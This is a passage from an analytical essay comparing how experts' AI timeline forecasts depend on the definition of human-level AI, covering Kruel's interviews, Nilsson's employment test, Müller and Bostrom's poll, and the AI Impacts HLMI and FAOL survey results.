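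Three of the five people in the third round answered the question about the four skills. J. Storrs Hall, an independent scientist who had written a book on strong AI, gave 2020, 2030 and 2040 as his dates for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, without commenting on the milestone. Kruel then asked how much more difficult it would be to build an AI substantially better than humans at the four skills. Hall asked "Difficult in what sense?" and suggested making 20,000 copies of the AI and organising them like Google or Apple. He regarded the difficulty as economic rather than technical. Hall, at least, counted an organisation of equally skilled copies as a better AI.

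Pei Wang, who was trying to build general-purpose AI, gave 2020, 2030 and 2050, almost the same dates as Hall. But Wang took "roughly as good as humans" to mean that the AI would process information by roughly the same principles as people. He said it need not behave as people do or have the same capabilities, because its body, experience and motivation would be different. A system could meet this description and still be a poor engineer, or write excellent programs and not meet it. If Wang had sent only the three dates, an analyst would have thought that the question was clear and that he and Hall closely agreed.

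Paul Cohen, an AI researcher at the University of Arizona, gave no dates. He wrote that he wished the answer were simple, but AI programs had been making modest scientific discoveries since the 1970s. If Kruel meant complete, autonomous scientists, Cohen saw little reason to think people wanted them. He expected researchers to spend another few decades developing assistants and tools for parts of the scientific process. His reply shows that the revised question named the skills but did not specify how much of the work the machine had to do unaided. A program that proposes good experiments to a human chemist and a program that runs a laboratory could both be called good at science.

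Uther had answered both the original questions and the version about cross-domain competence. He thought that asking about "automated science" was much clearer than asking about "human level AGI". The clearer question asked whether machines would ever overwhelmingly outperform humans at academic research, but not in what year. Uther answered that science was already heavily automated, with machines taking over the simpler tasks while people worked at higher levels of abstraction. He expected people always to have some role, perhaps like that of today's programme managers. He understood the question and gave an informative answer, but it has no date to plot on a timeline.

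The fifth person, Alan Bundy, did not answer Kruel's questions directly. He wrote that questions like these made him want to start by challenging their assumptions.

In the fourth round, eight people answered the new question and two answered the old one. Five of the eight gave all three dates. The table shows them with Hall and Wang, and includes anything they said about the milestone itself.

| Respondent | 10% | 50% | 90% | Remarks on the milestone |
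|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richard Loosemore | 2015 | 2020 | 2025 | None |
| Monica Anderson | 2020 | 2026 | 2034 | The machine must turn real problems into formal models by itself |
| J. Storrs Hall | 2020 | 2030 | 2040 | None |
| Pei Wang | 2020 | 2030 | 2050 | The machine works by the same principles as people |
| Eray Ozkural | 2025 | 2030 | 2045 | Training could take ten years after the right program exists |
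| Laurent Orseau | 2017 | 2032 | 2100 | Human level in most domains, 5 to 20 years after the core design |
| Kevin Korb | 2050 | 2200 | 2500 | None, but he thought it unrealistic to assume no disruptions |

Kruel had named four skills, but Orseau still answered about human level in most domains, adding that this applied if people really wanted to make the system human-like. The question did not distinguish between putting a problem into formulas and solving it, but Anderson did. The software package Mathematica already solves problems that a person has put into formulas, so she assumed Kruel meant machines that could do both.

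The other three explained why they would not give all the dates. John Tromp did not expect success in his lifetime, which he took to be about 40 more years, and would not predict beyond that. Michael Dyer thought Ray Kurzweil's mid-century forecast was at least 50 years too early. He gave no percentages because he wanted to separate the first breakthrough from the point when the technology becomes cheap enough to be common. Peter Gacs doubted that the question would be settled in this form, since people build machines to complement their abilities, not to compete with them. His only figure was at least 80 years until jokes about the stupidity of machines would be out of date.

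### Whether the answers improved

After the third round, a commenter wrote that moving away from the phrase "human-level" seemed to have improved the quality of the responses a lot. The evidence at that point was the replies from Hall, Wang and Cohen, plus Uther's replies to a version that still contained the phrase. Of the first three, one apparently answered the question as Kruel intended, another interpreted it in his own way, and the third declined to give a date. The commenter may have been thinking of the tone, since nobody called the new question meaningless, as Bentley had called the old phrase.

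The fourth round adds some support. The two people who answered the old question both had to decide what it meant. Leo Pape, a postdoctoral researcher at the Swiss AI institute IDSIA, took it to mean an embodied machine, which he expected to take at least several hundred years. Donald Loveland, who worked on automated theorem proving, said it was unclear what Kruel meant. He thought a machine might pass the simplest form of the Turing test in 20 years, but that full functional replacements for humans would probably take over 100. None of the eight people who answered the new question gave dates so far apart for two readings of the milestone.

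People who answered the new question also gave more complete answers. In the first four rounds, 7 of the 11 people who answered it gave all three dates, compared with 3 of the 10 who answered the old one. But these numbers are small. If the wording had made no difference and Kruel had divided the same 21 people at random, he would still have seen a gap at least this large, in either direction, about one time in five.

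Kruel did not divide the respondents at random. He wrote to whoever seemed suitable, including people his readers suggested, and most of those who gave three dates for the new question had a particular interest in general AI. His introductions describe Wang, Ozkural, Orseau, Loosemore and Anderson as working towards general or "strong" AI, and Hall had written a book about it. People who spend their careers on this have usually thought about when it might succeed, and may well be more optimistic than other researchers.

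The dates seem to depend more on the type of respondent than on the wording. Abram Demski, a doctoral student interested in AGI, answered the old question in 2012 and gave 2017, 2027 and 2062. Like Uther, he noted that the phrase could describe a system before or after some 20 years of training. TIME reports that Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, also gave a date for human-level machine intelligence, putting a 50% chance on 2028 in a 2011 LessWrong interview. Demski's and Legg's dates are close to those that Hall, Wang and Ozkural gave for the four skills. Korb, Tromp, Dyer and Gacs answered the new question, and all expected a much longer wait. Legg told TIME that he had made his prediction long before the interview, so Kruel's wording probably had little effect on it. People with a settled date in mind may give it for any milestone that sounds similar.

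Kruel changed several other things at the same time, which makes it even harder to tell how much the new definition mattered. The old list had grown to eight questions, some with conditional probabilities written as formulas. The new list had six, with far fewer formulas, and left out questions about current awareness of AI risk and its importance compared with other threats. His email also named the people he had already interviewed, so later respondents could have looked up the earlier answers or been more inclined to reply because people they knew had done so.

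Kruel was also still revising the questions while the replies came in. The commenter who praised the new wording suggested presenting unlikely scenarios as explicit hypotheticals and asking separately how probable they were and what would follow from them. Kruel objected that asking people to suppose a dangerous AI were possible, and then how important it would be to make it safe, would lead them to the answer he wanted. He did rewrite his question about making AI provably friendly. Of the eight people who got the new questions in the fourth round, four answered the old version of that question and four answered the rewritten version. After Korb complained that the probability of human extinction eventually happening is 1, Kruel added "within 100 years" to the extinction question as well.

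There is therefore decent evidence that the new definition reduced complaints about the phrase. It may have made people more willing to give dates. The interviews can't show that it changed anyone's forecast, because nobody in these rounds gave dates for both wordings.

### The totals

According to AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews*, Kruel interviewed 37 people. Twenty gave full numerical answers, with medians of 2025 for a 10% chance, 2035 for 50% and 2070 for 90%. These numbers come from a spreadsheet belonging to Luke Muehlhauser, a LessWrong writer who also interviewed researchers about AGI. AI Impacts quotes the final version of the question, including "or better, perhaps unevenly", and says Kruel asked each person "something similar". It does not list the twenty or say which version each answered.

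The medians almost certainly combine answers to the old and new questions. In the interviews, seven people gave three dates for the four skills, as the table shows. At least four others (Rohrer, Finin, Nilsson and Demski) gave three dates for "roughly human-level machine intelligence", though Nilsson's dates were for AI that can do most jobs, the milestone he had substituted. These eleven gave full answers as AI Impacts describes them, so they should be among the twenty.

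| Group | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven answers about the four skills | 2020 | 2030 | 2045 |
| Four answers to the old question | about 2030 | 2051 | 2086 |
| All eleven | 2020 | 2030 | 2062 |
| The twenty in the AI Impacts summary | 2025 | 2035 | 2070 |

The 21-year gap between the two groups' 50% dates shouldn't be attributed to wording, because the groups were very small and included different kinds of people. Adding Legg's 2028 to the old group barely changes its median, but the group's two earliest dates then both come from people interested in AGI. The combined median also depends on how many people of each kind replied. AI Impacts classified the 27 interviewees whose answers had enough detail. Ten were AGI researchers, thirteen worked in other parts of AI, one was a futurist, and three fitted no category. AGI researchers made up more than a third of these interviewees,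 a much larger share than in the field as a whole.

Some of the experts were forecasting when machines would match people at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. Others were forecasting machines that could do most jobs, systems that worked on human principles, or whatever "human-level" meant to them. The "2035" next to the final question therefore doesn't show that half of the experts expected machines to match people in those four fields by about then, though a reader who sees only that date would reasonably conclude that it does.

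### What the four skills leave out

The revised question no longer covers physical work, social skill and breadth. A machine could be an excellent programmer and mathematician and still be unable to lift a patient or fix a leaking pipe. Pape, who thought of human-level intelligence as embodied, told Kruel to get some replies from roboticists. Cohen thought a narrow area of science would be easier for machines than the common sense a home-help robot needs. Someone who wanted to know when machines will compete with most workers would learn little from a forecast date for the four skills.

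In the revised list that Uther answered, Kruel asked whether an AI with human-level skill at mathematics and programming could design another with sophisticated social skills. Uther saw a bottleneck because there was no mathematical model of people to load into a machine. He wrote that it would have to learn about people by interacting with them, which takes time and willing humans. Once it had a model, it could plan how to deal with people without further contact. Learning from everybody on the planet at once would speed this up, but some of the learning can't happen in parallel.

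However, naming a skill doesn't settle how much it includes. Uther observed that the main difficulty in automatic programming had been specifying what you wanted, and that computers were quite good at writing the program after that. A commenter joked that such tools already existed and were called compilers. Anderson thought that a programming task was 1% understanding programming and 99% understanding the complicated reality behind the specification. If she is right, a machine can't match a human programmer without much of the general knowledge that the new definition appears to leave out. Tromp similarly didn't expect machines to succeed at the four skills in his lifetime, because he thought they required too much understanding of the real world and too much social interaction.

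Respondents also disagreed about which abilities would come first. Dyer thought it much easier for computers to beat people at technical tasks than at understanding language, and would have preferred to ask when computers would understand language as well as people do. Anderson expected computers to understand language years before they could learn the sciences. She gave a 50% chance that a machine would understand a human language like a 14-year-old by 2018, eight years before her date for the four skills. Adding language to Kruel's list would have made Dyer's answer later and left Anderson's unchanged, because T depends only on the last skill machines acquire.

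Leaving out other skills would matter less if machines with the four skills could quickly acquire the rest, either by improving themselves or by designing better successors. Loosemore expected AI substantially better than humans at the four skills to follow immediately after the first AI to match them, since people could at least run it faster. Wang accepted that AI could become more powerful and know more than people, but expected that humans would always be better suited to some tasks. Hall pointed out that much of scientific research consists of running experiments and collecting data, which depend more on resources than on intelligence. A LessWrong commenter doubted that self-improvement would be rapid, because the world already has plenty of agents with professional human-level competence and progress with them isn't that fast. Copies of a program could work faster and in larger numbers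 than those professionals, but they would still have to wait for experiments to finish.

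## Definitions based on jobs and tasks

Some readers who wanted new wording for Kruel's question thought one of his respondents, Nils Nilsson, had already supplied it. Nilsson had argued since 2005 that "human-level" should refer to the work people do for pay. In an *AI Magazine* article that year, he proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test", which AI programs would pass if they could do the jobs humans ordinarily do. Researchers could measure progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines did acceptably.

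*robo habilis*, a Foresight Institute blog post about tests for general AI, reproduces part of the article, including a sample of 22 jobs from a public list called America's Job Bank. Nilsson (2008) used the same sample in the lecture slides *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* and put the full list at more than 1,500 jobs. The sample includes computer programmer, paralegal and geographer, but also dishwasher, roofer's helper, home health aide, and marriage and family counsellor. The employment test therefore covers the physical and social work that Kruel's four skills leave out.

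Nilsson expected some colleagues to object that nobody would ever automate all those jobs. He answered by asking what they thought "human-level AI" meant, since humans do all of them. This is a fair reply to anyone who wants to keep the phrase but lower the standard, but humans do all those jobs only collectively. No single person could do the 22 jobs in the sample well, let alone 1,500.

MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) accepts this point but still prefers the employment test to the alternatives it considers, which include the Turing test and earning a university degree. MIRI, a research institute concerned with risks from advanced AI, suggested making the employment test checkable by fixing a list of economically important jobs and setting a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving exams for a US commercial driving licence. It thought many unusually skilled people could pass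 nearly all the exams if they had a lifetime to train for each.

Nilsson also loosened the test within his own article, first requiring programs to do the jobs and then requiring only that the jobs could be automated, partly because many of today's jobs will probably disappear, as making buggy whips did. Elsewhere he wrote that real human-level AI would imply that "most of the tasks" people do for pay could be automated, which is less demanding than automating all of the jobs. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012), in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, quoted that sentence as a pragmatic goal for their field. They thought human intelligence was too varied for any detailed measure, and a rough goal was the best they could agree on.

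### Eighty percent of jobs

When Kruel asked for dates for "roughly human-level machine intelligence", Nilsson instead estimated when AI would be able to do around 80% of the jobs humans do, as well as humans or better. He gave a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2100.

Several LessWrong readers liked the new question, but others criticized it. One pointed out that an uncharitable reader could count jobs such as "hold this door open", in which case existing computers might already do 80% of jobs, possibly while switched off. Another replied that it was hard to say which interpretation was the charitable one, since it was unclear whether a threshold is more meaningful when it is easy or hard to meet.

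A definition that counts only full-time paid work must still specify how to weight the jobs. If every occupation counts equally, a job held by only one person, such as flossing horses' teeth, would count as much as truck driving, but it would count for almost nothing if occupations were weighted by their number of workers.

The choice of definition can change the date considerably. Suppose an economy has ten occupations, and machines match people at one more of them every five years, from 2030 to 2075. In the order machines match them, the occupations employ 30%, 25%, 10%, 10%, 5%, 5%, 5%, 4%, 3% and 3% of workers.

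| Threshold | Every occupation counts equally | Occupations count by workers |
|---|---|---|
| More than half | 2055 | 2035 |
| At least 80% | 2065 | 2050 |
| All | 2075 | 2075 |

Two people who agreed on all ten dates could still give answers 20 years apart for "more than half" if they weighted the occupations differently. If machines reached the largest occupations last, weighting by workers would give the later date instead. The weights make no difference only when the threshold is 100%.

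The same reader noticed that weights based on workers change over time. Once machines take over an occupation completely, its share of the workforce falls to zero. The people who used to work in it may find work that machines can't do. The share of current workers whose jobs machines could do would then drop just after machines had taken over a large occupation. Fixing the list of jobs and their weights at a particular date would solve this, but Nilsson didn't do so in his reply.

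Nilsson also told Kruel he would use the employment test to measure superhuman intelligence. He gave a 90% chance that a human-level system would improve itself to that level within five years, but only a 0.01% chance that badly done AI would cause human extinction this century. One reader found these numbers hard to reconcile. Another replied that doing 80% of human jobs is a much more limited achievement than general intelligence, so Nilsson's 2050 forecast was not about the kind of machine that worried the first reader. Nilsson had not explained how the same test could measure both human-level and superhuman intelligence.

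### Single tasks as milestones

A definition can also use a few tasks to represent the rest. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reports a survey of 21 participants in a 2009 conference on AGI. According to The Kurzweil Library's *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010), the survey asked about four milestones: passing the Turing test, solving problems as well as a third-grade schoolchild, doing Nobel-quality scientific work, and going beyond the human level.

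AI Impacts reports median dates for the Turing test of 2020 for a 10% probability, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. The 50% dates for the third-grade and Nobel milestones were 2030 and 2045. Respondents agreed only that superhuman AI would not come before the other milestones, so the order of these medians does not reflect a consensus. One expert argued that the Nobel milestone would be easier than the Turing test because a machine pretending to be a person has to hide its mental superiority. Another thought that passing the Turing test would take everything the Nobel milestone required, plus the ability to fake human irrationality and emotion.

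A task that seems to require human-level intelligence can turn out not to. MIRI notes that in 1958 Allen Newell and his co-authors thought a successful chess machine would seem to have reached "the core of human intellectual endeavor". Machines passed the best human players decades later, but by 2013 this had not obviously brought general AI any closer. Long lists of jobs are less prone to this problem because a specialized method that works for one job will rarely work for hundreds.

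### The Müller and Bostrom poll

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute asked about 550 people a question about jobs. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), they explain that they avoided the term "human-level intelligence" because they found the notion elusive and thought it "generates resistance". They doubted, as Hayes and Uther had, that intelligence could be compared along a single dimension. They also avoided existing terms such as "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence", which respondents might associate with particular groups or opinions.

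They therefore coined the label "high-level machine intelligence", or HLMI, for a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The definition covers what a machine does, not how it thinks, so someone who believes that only an evolved brain can resemble a human one could still answer. The new label has the same initials as "human-level machine intelligence", which Bostrom had used in a smaller survey in 2011, in almost the same question that Kruel sent out.

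One expert wrote back that they could not say what a "typical human" is, though Müller and Bostrom persuaded them to respond. The phrase could mean a typical member of the profession or a typical person, who can't perform surgery, for example. Müller and Bostrom presumably meant the first, but the definition doesn't rule out the second.

Müller and Bostrom later wrote that it might have been better to specify how many professions they meant by "most", and whether they meant most professions or the professions most working people do. In the invented economy above, the choice between those last two meanings changes the date from 2055 to 2035.

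They sent the questionnaire to four groups and received 170 responses, counting a few people more than once because they belonged to several groups.

| Group | Responses | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Participants in two conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
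| The 100 most cited authors in AI | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

Three of the four groups had a median of 2048 or 2050 for a 50% chance, but the pooled median was 2040, largely because 42% of the responses came from the AGI conferences. The medians also leave out anyone who ticked "never". Seven people did so for the 50% question and 28 for the 90% question. Counting those 28 as the latest answers would probably have moved the 90% median past 2075.

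The AGI group's dates are very close to those that the 2009 conference participants gave for the Turing test, and the 50% date is 2040 in both. Müller and Bostrom thought a machine that met their definition would very likely pass a classic Turing test, so similar dates are consistent. Another possible explanation is that people in this community gave the same date whatever the milestone, as some of Kruel's respondents may have done. The 2009 sample of 21 is too small to settle the question.

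In 2006, the organisers of a Dartmouth conference on AI used a much more demanding threshold and got very different answers. They asked the audience for the earliest date at which machines would simulate "learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of 123 people, 50 said it would take more than 50 years and another 50 said it would never happen. The audience was different too, so the definition may not explain the whole gap.

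The new definition did not satisfy everyone. The philosopher and long-standing AI critic Hubert Dreyfus called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom report that a number of respondents commented on the difficulty of formulating good questions, and far fewer on the difficulty of predicting. Their own conclusion departs from the definition, saying that AI systems will probably reach "overall human ability" by 2040–50. The definition requires less than that, since a machine could meet it by doing 60% of professions as well as a typical person while being useless at the other 40%.

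### The AI Impacts definitions, clause by clause

In its first survey, in 2016, AI Impacts kept the label HLMI but changed the definition, partly because it feared that people had read the earlier one as a fairly low level of performance, according to its *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). The new threshold was the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The questionnaire for the second survey, *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), has the same wording.

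The word "unaided" excludes the assistants and tools that Paul Cohen expected researchers to keep building. A program that drafts a contract for a lawyer to correct does not meet the definition. But people will presumably still build, repair and instruct the machines, and the definition doesn't specify when instructions count as aid. If a programmer spends an hour describing what she wants and receives finished software, she could argue either that the machine had help or that it didn't.

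The AI Impacts definition refers to "machines", whereas Müller and Bostrom defined a single system. A collection of machines that each excel at one task and can do nothing else would meet the AI Impacts threshold. A respondent who thinks of HLMI as one general mind may be forecasting something harder to achieve, or may expect that only general systems could practically cover every task.

"Every task" removes the ambiguity of "most" and the need to weight tasks. It also covers physical work, since the questionnaire makes no exception for it and later includes questions about folding laundry and running a race in a robot body. But one task that machines can't do is enough to delay the date, even if they can do everything else. The questionnaire also doesn't define "task". "Human workers" suggests paid work, but "every task", taken literally, includes unpaid tasks and tasks that don't yet exist.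 Many respondents probably read "every" as "nearly every", because the literal meaning is so strict.

"Better and more cheaply" requires machines to outperform workers and cost less. This rules out a system that costs $10 billion a year to match one employee, whereas "human-level" sets no limit on cost. However, the definition doesn't specify whether machines must outperform average workers or the best ones. Wages also differ greatly between countries and would probably fall wherever machines competed with people. Lower wages would make "more cheaply" harder to satisfy.

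AI Impacts then told respondents to ignore aspects of tasks for which being human is "intrinsically advantageous", such as being accepted as a jury member. Without this exception, a law reserving juries for people or a preference for human waiters could put the date off forever. The exception covers only aspects of a task, so a machine must still weigh evidence better than jurors do, even though no court would let it serve on a jury. The single example gives respondents little help with priests, actors or professional athletes. Some patients would say that being human is most of a nurse's job, and others wouldn't care whether the nurse was human.

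The instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption" separates what machines can do from what people choose to use them for, as Nilsson had, so respondents should disregard licensing laws, trade unions, customers' habits and slow investment. It doesn't specify how much work a feasible machine may still need. For narrower tasks, the same questionnaire defines a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could implement it in less than a year. The HLMI question sets no time limit, so a respondent could count a machine that would take ten years to build from existing knowledge, or count only one that already runs.

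### Full automation of labor

AI Impacts asked some respondents about occupations instead. It defined an occupation as fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers, and it repeated the two instructions about juries and adoption. Full automation of labor (FAOL) is the point at which this holds for all occupations, meaning that for each one "machines could be built to carry out the task better and more cheaply" than people could. "Could be built" is clearer than the HLMI wording because it doesn't require the machines to exist.

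It is less clear which occupations count. The questionnaire asked for dates for four "present-day occupations", including truck driver and AI researcher, and for an existing occupation that the respondent thought would be among the last to be automated. The definition of FAOL then refers only to "all occupations". If new occupations keep appearing because people are still better than machines at something, a respondent who counts them will give a later date than one who counts only today's occupations. The 2022 form also included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption, but only for HLMI, not for the occupation questions.

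Occupations consist of tasks, but people also do tasks that belong to no occupation. So if machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do every occupation, and

T(FAOL) ≤ T(HLMI),

where T is the year in which machines reach each threshold. AI Impacts points out that HLMI can't logically come first. Respondents nevertheless forecast it much earlier than FAOL. In AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a later analysis of the 2023 survey, the analyst pooled the answers to both questions.

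### Definitions limited to mental work

Many recent definitions leave out physical work. In 2024 interviews with 17 AI safety experts, the interviewer defined human-level AI as a system that can do roughly 100% of economically valuable cognitive tasks more cheaply than a human. The experts answered freely, and several first objected to the definition.

Critics most often complained that AI would struggle with a few odd cases long after it had become far better than people at most important tasks. Alex Turner thought the bar was much too high for the label "human-level", since no human can do anywhere near 100% of cognitive tasks. Daniel Filan asked whether the same rule would make humans "dog-level", presumably because people can't do everything a dog can. David Krueger objected that the standard would shift, because human-level AI would itself change which tasks are economically valuable.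 He preferred to ask whether a system had any significant cognitive deficit compared with humans, but people would still have to agree on which deficits are significant.

Ben Cottier noted that "when" could refer to the date human-level AI first exists in a laboratory, the date people use it widely, or the date it has much effect on the world, and that the first might come years before the others. Ryan Greenblatt thought it plausible that the first systems able to automate most human labour would seem much stupider than people in some ways and much smarter in others. Such systems could meet a definition based on work even if most observers denied that they were human-level.

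The Forecasting Research Institute, which repeatedly surveys experts and forecasters through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), wrote a definition that addresses some of these complaints. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

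With the 90% allowance, one unusual task in an occupation can't delay the date, but one occupation that is hard to automate still can. Fixing the professionals' performance at its 2025 level keeps the standard from rising as people start to work with AI. The words "commercially available" exclude systems that only a laboratory can use, which resolves Cottier's question. Forecasters still have to decide which occupations are mainly non-physical and what counts as a separate task. For example, a hospital doctor who reads scans, talks to patients and examines them by hand could be classified as doing mainly physical or mainly non-physical work.

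METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, uses a shorter definition. It defines AGI as AI that can automate "the vast majority" of non-physical work to the standard of an expert, including complicated projects that take months. The length of the projects matters because a system that answers an hour's worth of questions very well may fail at a longer job. The definition has no cost condition, and "the vast majority" raises the same weighting problem as "most" did in 2012.

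### Two thresholds called HLMI

The definitions differ on every point that a forecaster would need to know.

| Label | Threshold | Comparison person | Physical work | Cost condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nilsson's employment test | The jobs humans ordinarily do; progress is the fraction done acceptably | Not specified | In | None |
| Nilsson's reply to Kruel | Around 80% of human jobs, as well or better | Humans | In | None |
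| Baum and colleagues' third milestone | Nobel-quality scientific work | A Nobel-level scientist | Not specified | None |
| Müller and Bostrom's HLMI | Most human professions, at least as well | A typical human | In | None |
| AI Impacts' HLMI | Every task, better and more cheaply | Human workers | In | Cheaper than human workers |
| AI Impacts' FAOL | Every occupation, better and more cheaply | Human workers | In | Cheaper than human workers |
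| Human-level AI in the 2024 interviews | Roughly 100% of economically valuable cognitive tasks | A human | Out | Cheaper than a human |
| LEAP's AGI | At least 90% of useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | A 90th-percentile professional, as of 2025 | Out | At most five times the cost of human labour |
| METR's AGI | The vast majority of non-physical work, including months-long projects | An expert | Out | None |

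Two of the definitions share the acronym HLMI. Müller and Bostrom's HLMI has to match a typical human at most professions, with no limit on cost, while AI Impacts' HLMI has to beat human workers at every task and cost less. A machine that met the second definition would also meet the first, apart from any profession that depends on being human, but a machine could meet the first without meeting the second. An expert could therefore give a 50% chance of the first by 2040 and of the second by 2100 without contradiction, and a table would list both answers under "HLMI".

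## How far forecasts move when the wording changes

AI Impacts wrote the HLMI and FAOL questions to ask about much the same event in two ways. Both ask when machines will outperform people at everything, but HLMI divides the work into tasks and FAOL divides it into occupations. Each respondent got one of the two questions at random, so ESPAI also tests how wording affects forecasts.

### Who took part

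In every round, AI Impacts invited people who had recently published at leading machine learning venues. The 2016 and 2022 rounds covered two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2022 it invited a random half of the previous year's authors, because another survey was using the other half. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that 738 people replied, or 17% of those contacted. In 2023 AI Impacts added four more venues and emailed 20,066 addresses, of which 18,459 worked. It received 2,778 replies, a 15% response rate. A pilot had shown that payment raised the response rate, so it offered everyone $50 or an equivalent donation for a questionnaire expected to take about 16 minutes.

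AI Impacts collected the answers for its fourth round in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to Portfolio (2026), a Hungarian business news site, the researchers wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at the same six venues in 2023. They received 2,052 replies, or 10%, and analysed 1,580 of them after removing those from people they had invited by mistake.

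The researchers also randomly assigned half of the respondents to questions with fixed probabilities and the other half to questions with fixed years, and each person kept the same format throughout. The split between HLMI and FAOL was less even, with 1,714 usable answers about HLMI and 774 about FAOL in 2023.

To combine the answers, Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, a flexible curve often used for waiting times, to each respondent's three points, then averaged the curves at each date. The "50% date" is the year in which this average reaches 50%, so it can differ a good deal from the median respondent's answer. They treated "never" as a wait of 100 million years, which lowers the average at every relevant date.

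### Four rounds of answers

The table gives the combined forecasts for each round. The last column is the number of years from the survey year to a 50% chance of FAOL, divided by the number of years to a 50% chance of HLMI.

| Round | HLMI, 10% | HLMI, 50% | FAOL, 10% | FAOL, 50% | Gap at 50% | FAOL wait ÷ HLMI wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 | 77 years | 2.7 |
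| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 | 104 years | 3.8 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 | 69 years | 3.9 |
| 2024 | – | 2042 | – | 2098 | 56 years | 4.1 |

The figures for the first three rounds come from Grace and colleagues. The 2024 figures come from Portfolio, which gives only the 50% dates. Some published figures differ slightly. Grace and colleagues also give the 2016 FAOL date as 2136, and the 2022 HLMI date often appears as 2059 because the researchers later changed their code and data cleaning. The early FAOL dates are the least certain because they rest on 97 responses in 2016 and 202 in 2022.

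The gap between the occupation and task forecasts has narrowed from 104 years in 2022 to 56, but the wait for HLMI has shortened by about the same proportion. In each of the last three rounds, researchers asked about occupations gave a wait about four times as long as researchers asked about tasks.

### An order that can't be right

HLMI can't logically come before FAOL, because machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. In terms of probabilities, this means that for any date t,

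P(FAOL by t) ≥ P(HLMI by t).

The rule applies to each respondent with consistent beliefs. If everybody's FAOL curve is at or above their HLMI curve, the average FAOL curve is also at or above the average HLMI curve. Two random groups should therefore show the same order, apart from small differences due to chance.

The forecasts have the opposite order at every point that Grace and colleagues report, with high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) coming before full automation of labor (FAOL). In 2023, respondents gave FAOL a 10% chance by 2037. A lognormal curve through the two published HLMI points gives HLMI a chance of about 35% by the same year. By 2047, HLMI reaches 50%, while a similar curve for FAOL gives only about 18%. The 35% and 18% figures are rough, but the difference is far too large to result from the choice of curve.

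The later forecasts for FAOL are hard to explain by saying that an occupation is more than a collection of tasks. Besides taking blood pressure and changing dressings, a nurse decides which patient to see first, notices that someone has gone quiet, and answers for mistakes. But deciding and noticing are tasks as well, and respondents were told to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself. The FAOL definition even refers to an occupation as a task, since its condition is that machines could be built "to carry out the task" better and more cheaply. The remaining differences in the definitions should, if anything, lead to earlier forecasts for FAOL.

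Each respondent answered only one of the two questions, so the contradiction is between the groups and is hard to trace. It is also unclear which group's answers are further from what researchers believe. The HLMI group may have been thinking of something easier than the definition, the FAOL group of something harder, or both.

### Explanations for the gap

Grace and colleagues write, "We do not know what accounts for this gap in forecasts." They say it seems to be a framing effect (their term for a wording effect) if HLMI and FAOL refer to the same event, but that respondents may see the two as less closely connected, or other differences between the questions may matter. The earlier preprint (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) lists more possible explanations, some based on the team's experience of testing the questions. The published figures allow rough tests of several of these.

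Chance is easy to dismiss. The FAOL date was later by more than 50 years in all four rounds, with different respondents each time.

Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People who expect a war or a collapse in research funding would therefore give later dates for FAOL. To explain the whole gap, this effect would have to reduce a 35% chance by 2037 to 10%, which requires about a 70% probability that some disaster will stop AI from getting there in 14 years. Few researchers can have believed that in 2023, so the missing instruction probably accounts for a small part of the gap at most.

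The order of the questions is a more promising explanation. "All" and "every" both make the date depend on the last item to be automated, but only the FAOL group was prompted to look for that item. Before reaching the FAOL question, they had dated four particular jobs and one that they expected to be among the last to become automatable. Someone who has just predicted that judges' work won't be automatable until 2120 can hardly predict full automation by 2050. Respondents in the HLMI group had to think of the hardest task themselves, in a few seconds, and may have thought of typical tasks instead.

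This can't be the whole explanation, because the gap appears before respondents reach the question about the last job. In the 2023 results, the 50% dates for surgeon and AI researcher were both later than the date for HLMI. If a machine does every task better than people, it can do an AI researcher's job, so no single occupation should come after HLMI, whatever the respondent thinks about judges. By the time respondents gave a date for AI researcher, they may have thought about other jobs in detail, which could have made them more cautious. The word "occupation" alone may also have made them more cautious.

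Grace and colleagues suggested in the preprint that people may picture physical work when they think about automating occupations, but not when they think about automating tasks. The results for particular jobs don't fit this very well. AI research involves little physical work, yet respondents expected it to take longer to automate than surgery. The same pattern appears in the answers about the last occupation. The researchers sorted these into the categories of O\*NET, a database of American occupations, and the largest groups were:

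| Category | Answers |
|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 91 |
| Life, physical and social science | 77 |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 56 |
| Management | 49 |
| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | 39 |

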